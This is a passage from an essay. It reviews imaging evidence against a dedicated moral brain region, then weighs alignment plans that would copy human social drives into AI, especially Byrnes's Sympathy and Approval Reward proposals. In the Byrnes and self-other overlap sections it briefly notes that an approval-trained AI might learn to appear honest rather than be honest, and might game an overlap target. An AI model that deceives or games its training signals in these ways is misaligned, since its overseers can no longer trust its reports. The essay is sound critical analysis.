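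Young and Dungan argue that a uniquely moral brain region would have to respond only to moral judgements, and to all of them, whether they concern harm, fairness, loyalty, respect or purity. A region that responded to cruelty but not to cheating would fail this test, and copying it would give the software a conscience with large gaps.

No brain region has been shown to be reserved for morality. Young and Dungan say there is not even a disputed candidate, whereas neuroscientists do argue about whether the fusiform face area is reserved for faces.

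### Why activity does not reveal a function

Newspaper journalists often infer from a brain scan that a person was afraid, because the amygdala was active and the amygdala deals with fear. Poldrack calls this step, from brain activity back to a mental process, reverse inference. It is weak when the region is active during many different processes, so activity in such a region is weak evidence that someone is making a moral judgement.

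| | Region active | Region quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral experiments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other experiments | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

The region is active in 80% of the moral experiments, which sounds impressive. But someone who knows only that the region is active should put the chance that the experiment was about morality at 80 out of 440, or 18%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

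P(moral | active) = P(active | moral) × P(moral) ÷ P(active) = 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.18

If the region had been active in only 9 of the 900 other experiments, the figure would be 80 out of 89, or 90%. The strength of the inference therefore depends heavily on how often the region is active during other tasks, which an experiment on morality alone can't measure.

*Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* applies both directions of reasoning to Neurosynth, a database that links words in published imaging papers to the brain activity they report. Papers that use the word "moral" tend to report activity in many areas, including the amygdala, the insula (a fold of cortex involved in bodily feelings and disgust) and the dlPFC. In the reverse direction, from activity to the word, those three drop out, leaving the dmPFC, the vmPFC, the neighbouring orbitofrontal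 cortex, the TPJ and the precuneus, a midline area towards the back of the brain that helps people think about themselves and remember their past.

Activity in these areas makes a moral topic more likely, but that doesn't show that the areas are reserved for morality. The researchers also searched BrainMap, another database, and found 322 experiments of any kind that reported activity in the part of the right TPJ that moral dilemmas engage most. Their search of the moral literature had produced only 62 usable comparisons for the entire brain, so most of the 322 experiments were presumably not about morality.

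The distributed view also has a problem with reverse inference, which means inferring a mental function from the location of brain activity. Young and Dungan treat vmPFC activity as a sign of emotion, while *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* treats the same area as part of a general system for assigning value to food, money and praise as well as moral concerns. There is strong evidence that these areas do non-moral work, since they are active in so many non-moral tasks, but the claim that morality is "part emotion, part mind-reading" depends on labels for these areas that may be wrong.

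### Fifty studies in one map

Single imaging experiments usually have few participants, so researchers pool their results. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment* started from 712 possibly relevant articles and kept 50. In 28 of these, a total of 755 participants answered questions about acts that posed no dilemma, such as killing someone for money. In the other 22, a total of 713 participants answered questions about dilemmas, in which every option breaks some moral principle or does some harm.

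The method treats each reported peak of activity as a blurred ball, because its true position is uncertain, and looks for places where balls from different experiments overlap more than they would by chance. The researchers list a shared core for the two kinds of task: the left dmPFC, the right vmPFC, the TPJ on both sides, the left precuneus, the left orbitofrontal cortex and the right temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe. But the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal pole do not appear in the analysis of the dilemma experiments alone, so the case for a shared core is strongest for the dmPFC, the precuneus and the two TPJs.

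It is unclear whether that core is a moral system, because most of the non-dilemma experiments used control tasks with neutral material or questions about the meaning of words, neither of which needs much emotion or thought about other minds. Pooling the experiments reduces noise but doesn't remove a flaw that most of them share, and it makes the result look more convincing. When the researchers compared the shared areas with maps for other topics, they picked out four terms as relevant: "moral" and three about understanding minds, "theory mind", "mental states" and "mentalizing".

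The map also shows that dilemmas engaged the left dmPFC and both TPJs more, while plain wrongs engaged the left vmPFC, left orbitofrontal cortex, right precuneus and right temporal pole more. The researchers suggest that dilemmas require people to handle more conflict and think more about minds, while people judge plain wrongs more quickly, based on feeling. But the statistical threshold for these differences was lenient, and the two groups of experiments also differed in other ways. In 28 of the 30 dilemma comparisons, people said what they themselves would do, whereas in 24 of the 32 others they judged somebody else. A comparison limited to first-person questions had too few experiments to settle the matter.

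Thirteen of the comparisons concerned good conduct, such as helping or moral beauty, and these produced no reliable cluster anywhere. With so few comparisons, an effect could have been missed. Still, a region that handled judgments of right and wrong should respond to good conduct at least sometimes, so this smaller result may matter more than the larger ones to whether such a region exists.

Earlier meta-analyses differ from this one on several brain areas. One found consistent amygdala activity, which this one did not. Another found no significant activity for dilemmas, though it included only nine studies of them. The borders of the "moral network" depend a good deal on which experiments researchers include and how they sort them.

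### Different kinds of wrong

In 2011, Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues tested whether the brain treats different kinds of wrong alike. They scanned people who were judging stories about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust, and found largely separate patterns of activity. Dishonesty involved areas linked to thinking about minds, disgust involved areas linked to emotion, and harm involved areas linked to understanding actions. When they compared all the moral stories with neutral ones, they found a single peak, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. But this region was also active for harmful and dishonest acts that the participants did not think wrong, so its activity did not depend on whether they judged an act to be wrong.

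FeldmanHall and colleagues varied difficulty instead of subject matter. They had 51 people rate 65 scenarios and kept 24, six in each of four groups: difficult moral, easy moral, difficult non-moral and easy non-moral. In one difficult moral scenario, the choice was whether to smother a crying baby to save a hidden family from soldiers. In an easy moral one, it was whether to help an injured child at the roadside, and in an easy non-moral one, whether to leave walnuts out of a recipe if you dislike them. A scenario counted as difficult if raters split almost evenly over what to do, and as easy if more than 80% agreed.

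Another 38 people then made the choices in a scanner. Compared with non-moral choices of similar difficulty, difficult moral choices raised activity in both TPJs and lowered it in the vmPFC. Easy moral choices had the opposite effect. So two of the most popular candidates for a moral region each became less active during one kind of moral decision, which fits poorly with the requirement that a moral region handle all moral decisions.

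The experiment matched the scenarios well for difficulty, but raters found the moral ones more emotionally involving. The researchers had also defined a scenario as moral if the choice could significantly affect other people, so the moral scenarios were bound to involve other people's interests more than the recipe did. The comparison therefore cannot separate moral thought from social thought.

*Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for something common to all moral judgement. It reports the experiment in which a model could identify from brain activity which kind of violation a person was judging. The control was better than most. It described people breaking social conventions, for example by drinking coffee with a spoon, so both conditions involved a broken norm.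 Across the moral foundations, from harm to sanctity, moral violations produced more activity than conventional ones in the medial prefrontal cortex, the TPJ and the posterior cingulate, which is next to the precuneus.

That result meets the "all" half of the test better than anything in Parkinson's study. It does not meet the "only" half because, according to UC Santa Barbara's account, the shared areas overlapped strikingly with those people use to think about other minds. Participants also took longer over the moral violations. These probably made people think harder about minds, since the motives for cheating in an exam are more interesting than those for drinking coffee with a spoon. To rule this out, the study would need to compare moral violations with breaches of convention whose motives are equally interesting.

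Hopp describes each foundation as using general social cognition while also having its own neural signature, which would explain how the model could tell the violations apart even though the areas are shared. His team compares this to a visual area that is active for both houses and faces, but in a different fine-grained pattern for each. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews further imaging work on moral concerns and reports the same combination of overlapping areas and separable patterns.

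Chen (2025) found something similar without asking for judgements. Participants watched a feature film in the scanner while the researchers tracked four moral dimensions of its scenes, which they called virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. The dimensions produced markedly different activity but shared a common basis, particularly in the TPJ. A film is closer to life than a one-line story, but it is harder to control because cues such as ominous music tend to accompany the villains.

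### The same pictures with two questions

Zhu and colleagues went furthest in making the moral and non-moral tasks alike. They started with 98 pictures of social situations, including robberies, domestic abuse and sports matches, and used seven pilot experiments to arrive at 73 across which the seriousness of the wrong was unrelated to the picture's size on the screen. Fifty-three people rated all the pictures and then saw them in pairs inside a scanner. In some blocks they chose the picture with the worse moral violation, and in others the one that covered more of the background. Both tasks used the same pictures and buttons.

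The researchers described the choices with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. When the total reaches a threshold, the person presses a button. The average speed at which the total grows is

δ = k × E

where E is the difference between the two pictures, in moral rating or in area, and k measures how efficiently the person uses that difference. If two pictures differ by 28 points in moral seriousness, the total grows seven times as fast as it would if they differed by 4. A small E means high conflict between the options, and so slower choices and more errors.

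The same version of the model fit both tasks best. People who were efficient or cautious in one task also tended to be so in the other, with correlations of 0.45 for efficiency and 0.54 for caution, as measured by the threshold. So far, moral choice looks like ordinary choice based on different evidence.

As moral conflict rose, activity increased in the back part of the right TPJ, the dlPFC and the dmPFC. As conflict over area rose, activity increased in visual cortex and fell in the left TPJ and the front part of the right TPJ. No region responded significantly to both kinds of conflict. In a direct comparison of the two tasks, the right TPJ and the dlPFC responded more strongly to moral conflict, but the dmPFC's response did not reliably differ.

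This result is a real problem for the idea that one general mechanism in one place resolves all conflicts between options. The design rules out differences in the pictures and hand movements as explanations. General effort is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers controlled for response time, which correlated with activity in much the same areas in both tasks.

The design does not rule out mind-reading or emotion as explanations for the result. People have to consider what the attackers intended and how the victims feel to judge which of two assaults is worse, but they can measure a picture's area without noticing the people in it. Zhu and colleagues avoided social controls because asking about a person's gender or race might itself provoke moral thoughts. That is a sensible reason, but it means the study lacks the crucial comparison between moral judgments and other social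 judgments. Other studies also find activity in the back part of the TPJ when people think about minds. Zhu and colleagues present their result as support for the "social brain" hypothesis, on which living in groups gave humans special machinery for social information. That machinery could be specialised for social life as a whole and still have no part reserved for morality.

Researchers could ask people a third question about the same pictures, such as which one shows the more frightened person or the person with the more elaborate plan. If the right TPJ tracked moral conflict but not conflict over fear or planning, it would be the first serious candidate for a region reserved for morality.

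The experiment also complicates the account of morality as valuation. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* reports that the brain's representations of moral values largely overlap with those of other values, in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a reward area deep in the brain. Zhu and colleagues found no significant response in either area, even when they looked at how bad the chosen picture was. They suggest that earlier experiments engaged these areas because participants had to trade morals against money, which requires a common scale. If so, the vmPFC may matter much less when a person decides which of two strangers behaved worse than when that person is tempted to keep a wallet.

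### Is morality one kind of thing?

All these experiments assume that moral judgements belong together in some way that could show up in the brain. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley reject this assumption, arguing that moral judgements share no feature that would let scientists generalise about all of them and nothing else. Condemning a murder, a broken promise and sex between siblings would then be different mental acts that happen to have one name. The word "weed" is similar, because gardeners find it useful even though weeds share no structure that other plants lack.

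If this argument is right, the failure to find a moral region is to be expected, and better scanners will not help. Parkinson's results fit the argument well, perhaps unsurprisingly, since Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley both worked on that study. Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on Hopp's study, which fits less well because some brain areas were active for all the moral violations.

Developmental psychologists made the best-known attempt to say what moral judgements have in common by distinguishing moral rules from conventions. Most children say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would still be wrong. On this account, a moral rule holds everywhere and does not depend on authority. Young and Dungan report that the distinction has since become controversial and that psychologists have been slow to produce a precise replacement.

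Schein and Gray's proposed harm template would restore unity by making all moral judgement about harm. Young and Dungan mention the possibility that moral judgements are instead alike in their consequences, perhaps always leading to some form of punishment or reward, or to a choice of friends and allies. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* similarly describes the moral sense as a collection of capacities that evolved because they helped unrelated people cooperate.

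A common purpose would make morality a legitimate category for psychologists, but it would not mean that morality has a common mechanism. Sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz watches all tell the time, but nobody could learn how a watch works by looking for the part it shares with a sundial. The disunity argument is therefore strongest against the proposal's assumption that there is a single mechanism to copy, even if morality has a single purpose. It is weaker against a more modest plan to copy only what people use to judge harm, for example, and use some other method for the rest of morality.

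### A special combination of ordinary parts

Mikhail's procedure suggests that only the last step of moral judgment, which combines general inputs into a verdict, is specifically moral. If so, defenders of a moral faculty can accept nearly all the imaging evidence. That step might be small, and fMRI could easily miss it. FeldmanHall and colleagues, for example, analysed their images in cubes 3 mm across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and then blurred them further. A few thousand specialised cells scattered among general ones would not show up as a separate region.

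Young and Dungan reply that combining inputs does not require a special faculty. People judge the volume of a glass from its height and width, and nobody supposes that part of the brain is reserved for judging volume. They allow that one of the inputs might be special to morality. For instance, the concept of hurting someone may not have much use outside moral thought. If that concept turned out to be inborn and distinctively moral, the dedication claim could still apply to it, but it would be only one ingredient of moral judgement.

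Another reply is that a network of regions may be specialised for morality through its connections, even if none of the regions is. The dmPFC, the TPJ and the precuneus might each do general work, yet exchange signals in a particular way only when someone is making a moral judgement. Maps of where activity occurs would miss this, because they do not show how regions exchange signals.

Zhu and colleagues looked for such patterns of exchange. As moral conflict rose, activity in the right TPJ became more closely coupled with activity in the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, and activity in the dmPFC became more closely coupled with activity in the left visual cortex and the precuneus. Of these four links, only the one between the dmPFC and the left visual cortex was reliably stronger for moral conflict than for conflict over area. The researchers suggest that people may have to look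 harder at a picture to work out what the agents in it are doing. People would presumably do the same to answer a non-moral question, such as who is winning a fight.

The idea of a moral network is coherent, but there is little evidence for it. Such a network would have to pass the same test that the individual regions failed, by showing its characteristic pattern in all moral judgements and in no other judgements that are equally emotional and social. Hopp's separable signatures make the first requirement harder to meet, because they suggest that the pattern differs from one kind of wrong to another.

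Even if such a network exists, it would be much harder to copy than a single region. An engineer would have to reproduce how the brain assigns value, infers what other people think and uses memory, as well as the timing of the signals between these processes. A map of which areas are active doesn't contain this information.

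## The view that inborn social drives could be copied into AI

If a moral verdict draws on much of the brain, an engineer may do better to ask what made the person care about right and wrong. Prinz and Sterelny think that children learn morality from the people around them, but scolding only teaches a child who minds being scolded. Some alignment researchers therefore want to find the inborn social drives behind such caring, such as distress at someone else's pain or pleasure in someone else's approval. They would build something similar into an AI system and let it learn morality from there. The imaging evidence doesn't count against this plan, because the plan doesn't require the adult brain to have a moral region.

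### Generators of values

Berg made an early version of the case in *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022). Many AI safety schemes rely on a human judge. In one, two AI systems debate a question and a person decides which of them won. Berg asked why anybody finds that reassuring. Most people would not want a psychopath in the judge's chair, so he concluded that our trust rests on something specific that most human brains do. He calls it prosocial cognition, and his plan for using it has two steps:

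1. Bring together the best research on the social brain, especially mathematical models, into a rigorous account of the algorithms behind prosocial behaviour.
2. Build a refined version of those algorithms into a future AGI.

If this worked, the AI might no longer need the human judge. (Berg later did prosocial alignment research at the company AE Studio.) But the psychopath example shows less than it seems to, because ordinary social instincts are not enough to make someone trustworthy. A fanatic can love his children and cry at films and still not be safe to trust.

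In *Neuroscience and Alignment* (2024), Garrett Baker, another alignment researcher, also takes the human brain as the working example to study. He hopes that it contains "clean values or generators of values", meaning mechanisms that researchers could understand without understanding everything else. A generator is whatever leads a person to hold a value, such as a dislike of cruelty.

Baker also considers what follows if he is wrong and human morality needs nearly every computation in the brain. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, hoping the models will pick up human values. On this argument, that training would fail, because a language model does not simulate a whole brain and so would lack something that morality needs. Only an emulated brain would work, which would be a problem for the neuroscientists and for almost everyone else trying to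 give AI human values.

The argument is clever but too strong. Even if human morality uses the whole brain, a different system might reach the same verdicts in a different way, as the two calculators do when they multiply. Many developers would also settle for less than a complete human morality. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations need only produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets, even if the concepts behind them are strange. So Baker's conditional applies much more to people who want to reproduce human values in full than to people who want a machine that won't lie or help poison anyone.

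A reader of Baker's essay objected on different grounds, arguing that values might be hard to find in the brain even if they are separable from the rest of it, because researchers would first have to decide what they meant by a value. Baker replied that researchers can start with a definition and then look for a match, and that the definition only has to work for brains and machine-learning systems. That is reasonable, but Baker is conceding that researchers can't determine what counts as a value from the brain alone.

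### A brain in two parts

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has given the most detailed account of what the generators might be. He set out his theory in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and posted a revised version as a preprint in May 2026. The theory divides the brain into two systems.

The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It starts life with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in some detail, and these circuits supply the brain's basic rewards, so that eating is good when you're hungry and pain is bad.

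Byrnes draws on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI. Programmers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to act in ways that score well. He regards the steering subsystem as the brain's reward function. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who explains and defends the theory in the magazine Asterisk, gives squirrels as an example. A squirrel's cortex is built much like a person's, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to talk and to deceive one another. On Byrnes's theory, this is because their steering subsystems reward different things.

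On this account, concepts such as "theft", "promise", "cousin" and "unfair" are learned patterns in a person's cortex, not inherited ones. The imaging studies of moral judgement looked mostly at the cortex of adults, so an engineer would learn from them about the results of moral learning but very little about what drove it.

### How an inborn circuit can react to a friend

The theory has an obvious difficulty. Suppose your acquaintance Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. On Byrnes's account, the sting you feel comes from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of Rita, politics or stupidity. Those concepts are patterns of activity in the cortex that differ from person to person, so no gene could specify in advance which neurons to connect to the sting. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Byrnes calls this a symbol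 grounding problem, borrowing the term for the problem of how symbols get connected to what they stand for.

Genes can at least build crude detectors. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem with its own visual input, responds to simple patterns such as the outline of a face or the scuttle of a spider. It makes mistakes (a centipede may set it off), and it responds to a spider only when the spider is in view. Yet people also tense up when told there is a spider behind them.

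Byrnes's solution is a set of small circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes in activity from the learning subsystem and learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as fear, crying or goosebumps. When the prediction is wrong, the circuit adjusts its connections. An assessor that has learned to predict fright at the sight of spiders will also respond to the word "spider", because the sight and the word produce overlapping activity in the cortex. Its output goes through a fixed connection to the steering subsystem, which can then produce the fright even when no spider is present. Marblestone says there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits.

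Byrnes works through the example of a small child's fear of strangers. Here the child is called Mia, and the stranger is her uncle.

1. On his first visit, Mia's inborn detectors register an adult. Her Thought Assessors predict nothing in particular, so a circuit that produces fear of unfamiliar adults takes over. The assessors adjust, and his face now predicts fear.
2. He stays for the afternoon and brings out a toy. Nothing bad happens and the fear dies down. The assessors adjust again.
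3. On his next visit, his face predicts play and comfort, and these predictions keep the fear from starting.

Byrnes offers this as practice in using his model and doesn't insist that it happens in children, but it shows how the theory is meant to work. Genes could plausibly specify a rule such as "fear adults unless you have learned to expect comfort from them". With a little experience, that rule produces fondness for one particular man.

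### From a wince to a rule

To learn morals from her uncle, Mia must also react to what he feels. Byrnes thinks she does this with the same circuits that predict her own feelings. An assessor that has learned to predict a cringe when something hits her in the stomach will also respond weakly when something hits her uncle there, because her thoughts of the two events overlap. Byrnes calls this weak response a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. It need not be kind, because even enjoying a rival's misery requires first registering that the rival is miserable.

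Mia's brain also has to distinguish his feelings from her own. Byrnes suggests that when her detectors register a person, her attention to her own body briefly lapses. The feeling active in her cortex at that moment then probably fits the person in front of her, so the steering subsystem can treat it as his. The assessor stops learning during the lapse, so it stays calibrated to her own feelings.

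The next part is what Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit. He presents it as a diagram, but it comes to roughly this:

reward = f × a × p

Here p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, a is how much the encounter matters to Mia (her level of arousal), and f is positive if she regards the person as a friend and negative if she regards them as an enemy. Suppose her uncle seems displeased, so that p is −3 in arbitrary units, and a is 2. If she regards him as a friend and f is 1, her reward is −6, which feels bad. If she regarded him as an enemy and f were −1, the same displeasure would give her a reward of +6.

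In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's effects into four kinds, depending on whom the other person is thinking about.

| | They are thinking of something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

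Byrnes argues that one circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval because it responds most strongly when somebody turns to look at you or speaks to you, and at those moments that person is almost always thinking about you. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) likewise describes Approval Reward as strongest when two people are paying attention to each other.

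Now suppose that Mia, at fourteen months, pulls the cat's tail. Her uncle feels sorry for the cat and cross with her. He turns to her and winces. If Byrnes is right, the following happens in a second or so:

1. Mia's detectors register a face turning towards her and a sharp intake of breath.
2. Her attention to her own body lapses, and her cortex settles on the feeling that fits his face, which is displeasure.
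3. The assessor that predicts her own displeasure responds.
4. Because he is a friend and his full attention is on her, she gets a strong negative reward.
5. Her learning subsystem attaches the bad feeling to what she was doing just before, which was pulling the tail.

After a few such episodes, just the thought of pulling the tail brings back a little of the wince, even when her uncle isn't there. As she gets older and learns the concepts, she may come to think of herself as kind to animals and be proud of it.

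None of the five steps contains a moral rule. If her uncle had laughed, Mia would have learned that tormenting the cat pleases him. The drive passes on whatever the adult feels strongly about, so it does not meet the dedication claim. The same drive that teaches a toddler not to hurt cats will later make her want a fashionable brand of trainers. An AI with a copy of this drive would seek approval, and its morals would depend on the people giving that approval.

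Other scholars give approval a similar role without Byrnes's neuroscience. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped to spread norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes rejects the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. Byrnes could accept much of this, since the drives he describes are not specialised for processing rules.

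People follow norms and also punish those who break them. A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) objected that a desire for approval can't explain how punishment got started. Mia can win her uncle's approval by scolding a cousin who teases the cat, but only if her uncle already knows that people who care about cats scold those who tease them.

Byrnes replied with an example of two sisters whose parents are choosing dinner. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice gets angry with her. Everyone learns from many such quarrels that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. After that, getting angry at a rule-breaker shows others that you favour the rule, and pleases those who favour it too. The reader found this plausible. But Byrnes has not worked out how Alice's brain switches from treating Beth as a friend to treating her as an enemy.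 His answer also makes moral anger depend on the bottom row of the table, which he would prefer to leave out of an AI.

### Mice, songbirds and missing neurons

Marblestone draws evidence for the theory from several animals. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put its detailed, species-specific instructions in those areas and left the cortex as a general learner, but also if those areas simply had many different bodily jobs to do. The finding therefore supports the division into two subsystems better than it supports any claim about social life.

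Experiments on social needs in mice are more relevant. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company when reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another set of hypothalamic neurons that combine a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. So the hypothalamus does contain social drives, at least in mice, but wanting company is very different from caring what others think of you.

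Young songbirds provide the best evidence that a brain can base rewards on something it has learned. They memorise an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times, and their dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised version or further from it. These signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre. This fits the idea of many specialised teaching signals.

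None of these findings tests the parts of the theory that matter most for morality, which are the momentary reading of another person's feelings and the switch between friend and enemy. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes considers the two subsystems rock-solid but calls the compassion/spite circuit speculative and oversimplified at best. As far as he knows, nobody has found the friend and enemy neurons. He guesses they are two small groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do.

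He cites a 2014 experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them, which seems to fit his proposed circuit. But he notes that a rat might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require it to read the other rat's feelings.

The theory is also rather hard to disprove. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests, with low confidence, that an unusually strong reaction to other people's attention leads to narcissistic personality disorder, but that if the reaction is so strong it becomes unpleasant, the person avoids attention and the result is autism. If a stronger reaction can make people either crave attention or avoid it, only measuring the reaction directly could show that the theory was wrong. Byrnes does suggest how to begin, by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying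 each destination in turn.

### What Byrnes would build

In July 2026, Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, after four months of work on how to use such drives in a machine. He imagines that somebody has already built a ruthless AGI that learns as the cortex does, and that its makers ask him what reward function to write. This is a large assumption. Marblestone observes that nobody trains today's language models this way, and that if such models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, the theory has little bearing on AI safety. Byrnes expects that they won't be enough.

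Byrnes would not copy all human drives. Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward could be removed by making f always positive in the formula. An AI without spite could still oppose bullies, because it could feel sympathy for their victims and plan accordingly. But the circuit uses one's own feelings to detect other people's. An AI that has never felt spite might fail to recognise it, so Byrnes wonders whether the AI would need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

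Byrnes would keep two rewards, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and both can go wrong. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. Approval Reward counteracts this, because it leads people to take pride in respecting others' wishes and following shared norms. Byrnes reasons that some strength of Sympathy Reward must be enough to matter without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what that strength is.

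In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes a less dramatic fault in sympathy. If another person's suffering hurts you, you can stop the hurt by helping, but you can also look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy, or stop seeing them as a person. The drive that rewards charity therefore also rewards callousness. It can respond to things that cannot suffer, too, such as teddy bears. An engineer would have to decide who or what the AI should sympathize with. Byrnes leans towards people only, reasoning that people mostly want animals treated well and the AI would care about what people want.

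His list of what the code would need has three items:

1. Concepts of human emotions, labelled so that the rest of the code can find them. The AI might have similar emotions itself and work from those, or programmers might look inside a trained model for such concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second method.
2. A way to make sure the AI uses these concepts when it is attending to a person. Ordinary face and voice detectors would help.
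3. Rewards that depend on the result. Watching videos of people could be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward needs live people who react to what the AI does.

Programmers could choose whose approval counts. But even a sensible person's approval would reward the AI for looking honest to that person, and Byrnes thinks an AI would learn to do that sooner than it would learn honesty.

Byrnes therefore prefers a less direct method. People who love wine tend to admire those who know about it, and then to take pride in their own knowledge. Similarly, an AI with a strong inborn dislike of confusion might come to admire clear and truthful thinkers and take pride in being one. Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits that it resembles him. Its job would be to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found. He says that he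 hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives look worse.

Another problem is deciding when the Thought Assessors should stop learning. Goslings learn what their mother looks like between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. If the first suitable object they see is a boot, they follow the boot, and later experience doesn't correct them. An AI whose assessors froze early would risk the same kind of mistake, because its understanding of the world would keep changing while its gut reactions stayed the same. If the assessors never froze, the AI would eventually meet situations where their training signals no longer matched what the programmers intended. Byrnes at first finds both options unacceptable, but he tentatively chooses continued learning because humans already live with that risk. He also discusses at length whether a wish for human approval would survive in a system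 far more powerful than any human.

### Self-other overlap and maternal instincts

AE Studio's self-other overlap training borrows less from the brain. It starts from the idea that empathy involves representing other people in much the same way as oneself. Developers give a model pairs of sentences that differ only in whom they concern, such as one about what the model wants and one about what Bob wants. They then adjust the model so that its internal activity is more similar for the two. They hope this will make deception harder, because deceiving Bob requires the model to keep what Bob believes separate from what it believes itself.

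This resembles the overlap between "my stomach" and "his stomach" in Byrnes's theory, but that overlap is only a signal and provides no motive until a separate circuit turns it into kindness or spite. A useful model also has to distinguish itself from other people for innocent reasons, such as explaining to Bob something he doesn't know. Byrnes argues that in a brain that never stops learning, a desire disappears unless real rewards keep confirming it, so an accidental concern for others would fade. That objection is weaker against a model that stops learning after training.

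*Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* proposes using overlap as a test of alignment. If overlap appears in a model that nobody has rewarded for it, that may be a sign that alignment has worked. Developers can't also use overlap as a training target, because a model trained to show it will do so whether or not it has become any kinder.

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the bolder suggestion of giving AI "maternal instincts". According to Marblestone, Hinton reasons that a baby strongly controls its mother even though she is far more intelligent and powerful. Marblestone calls the idea wacky-sounding but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme in which scientists would look for the steering circuits behind maternal care and compare them across related species.

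Parental care is an appealing model because it is one of the few cases in which the stronger party reliably serves the weaker, but it isn't reliable enough. In *What can we learn from parent-child-alignment for AI*, a father writes that he would usually put his children's interests before his own and that evolution seems to have solved the alignment problem in this special case, but that countless parents neglect or abuse their children. Even a devoted mother overrules her baby many times a day. She decides when it sleeps and what it may put in its mouth, and most adults would not want an AI to look after them that way.

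Byrnes says in a footnote to his notes that the engineering behind companionate love probably doesn't differ in any interesting way from that behind sympathy and approval. If so, calling the goal "maternal instincts" still leaves the hard part, which is writing the reward function. Brian Christian takes a wider view of care in an article for the journal *Daedalus*. According to CHAI's *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), he traces how alignment research has moved from simple rewards towards something more like a caring relationship, and discusses both the promise and the limits of machine care.

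### Is human morality good enough to copy?

People are jealous, short-sighted and often cruel, so perhaps nobody should copy their moral instincts into a powerful AI. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also draw on evolutionary debunking arguments that we have reason to distrust some of our values because of how natural selection shaped them. For instance, selection would favour caring more about relatives than about strangers whether or not relatives matter more.

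This objection is more serious for copied drives than for copied judgements. An adult's judgements have at least been shaped by argument and experience, whereas the drives come more or less directly from natural selection.

Berg first replies that engineers could copy altruism and leave out envy. He suspects this is too easy, because a capacity to love your neighbour may come with a capacity to hate whoever kills your neighbour. Byrnes, whose example is someone who opposes bullies without spite, is more hopeful. Berg also replies that the objection is itself human moral reasoning. People can notice their own faults and want to correct them, and he thinks this ability may be the most important thing to copy.

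His second reply has some force, since anyone who condemns human morality must use human morality to do so. But on Byrnes's account, moral reasoning consists largely of trying out thoughts and noticing which feel right, and the same social drives produce much of that feeling. People who criticize their own morality would then correct some of the errors these drives cause but keep the rest. People also had these drives throughout the thousands of years it took them to turn against slavery.

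Byrnes supports copying human social drives because he sees no better option. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if people can't, we are in trouble anyway. This shows only that a good result is possible. Byrnes accepts that some people help and others make things worse, so he next wants to study how differences in inborn drives produce different adult personalities.

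### Is the brain too complicated?

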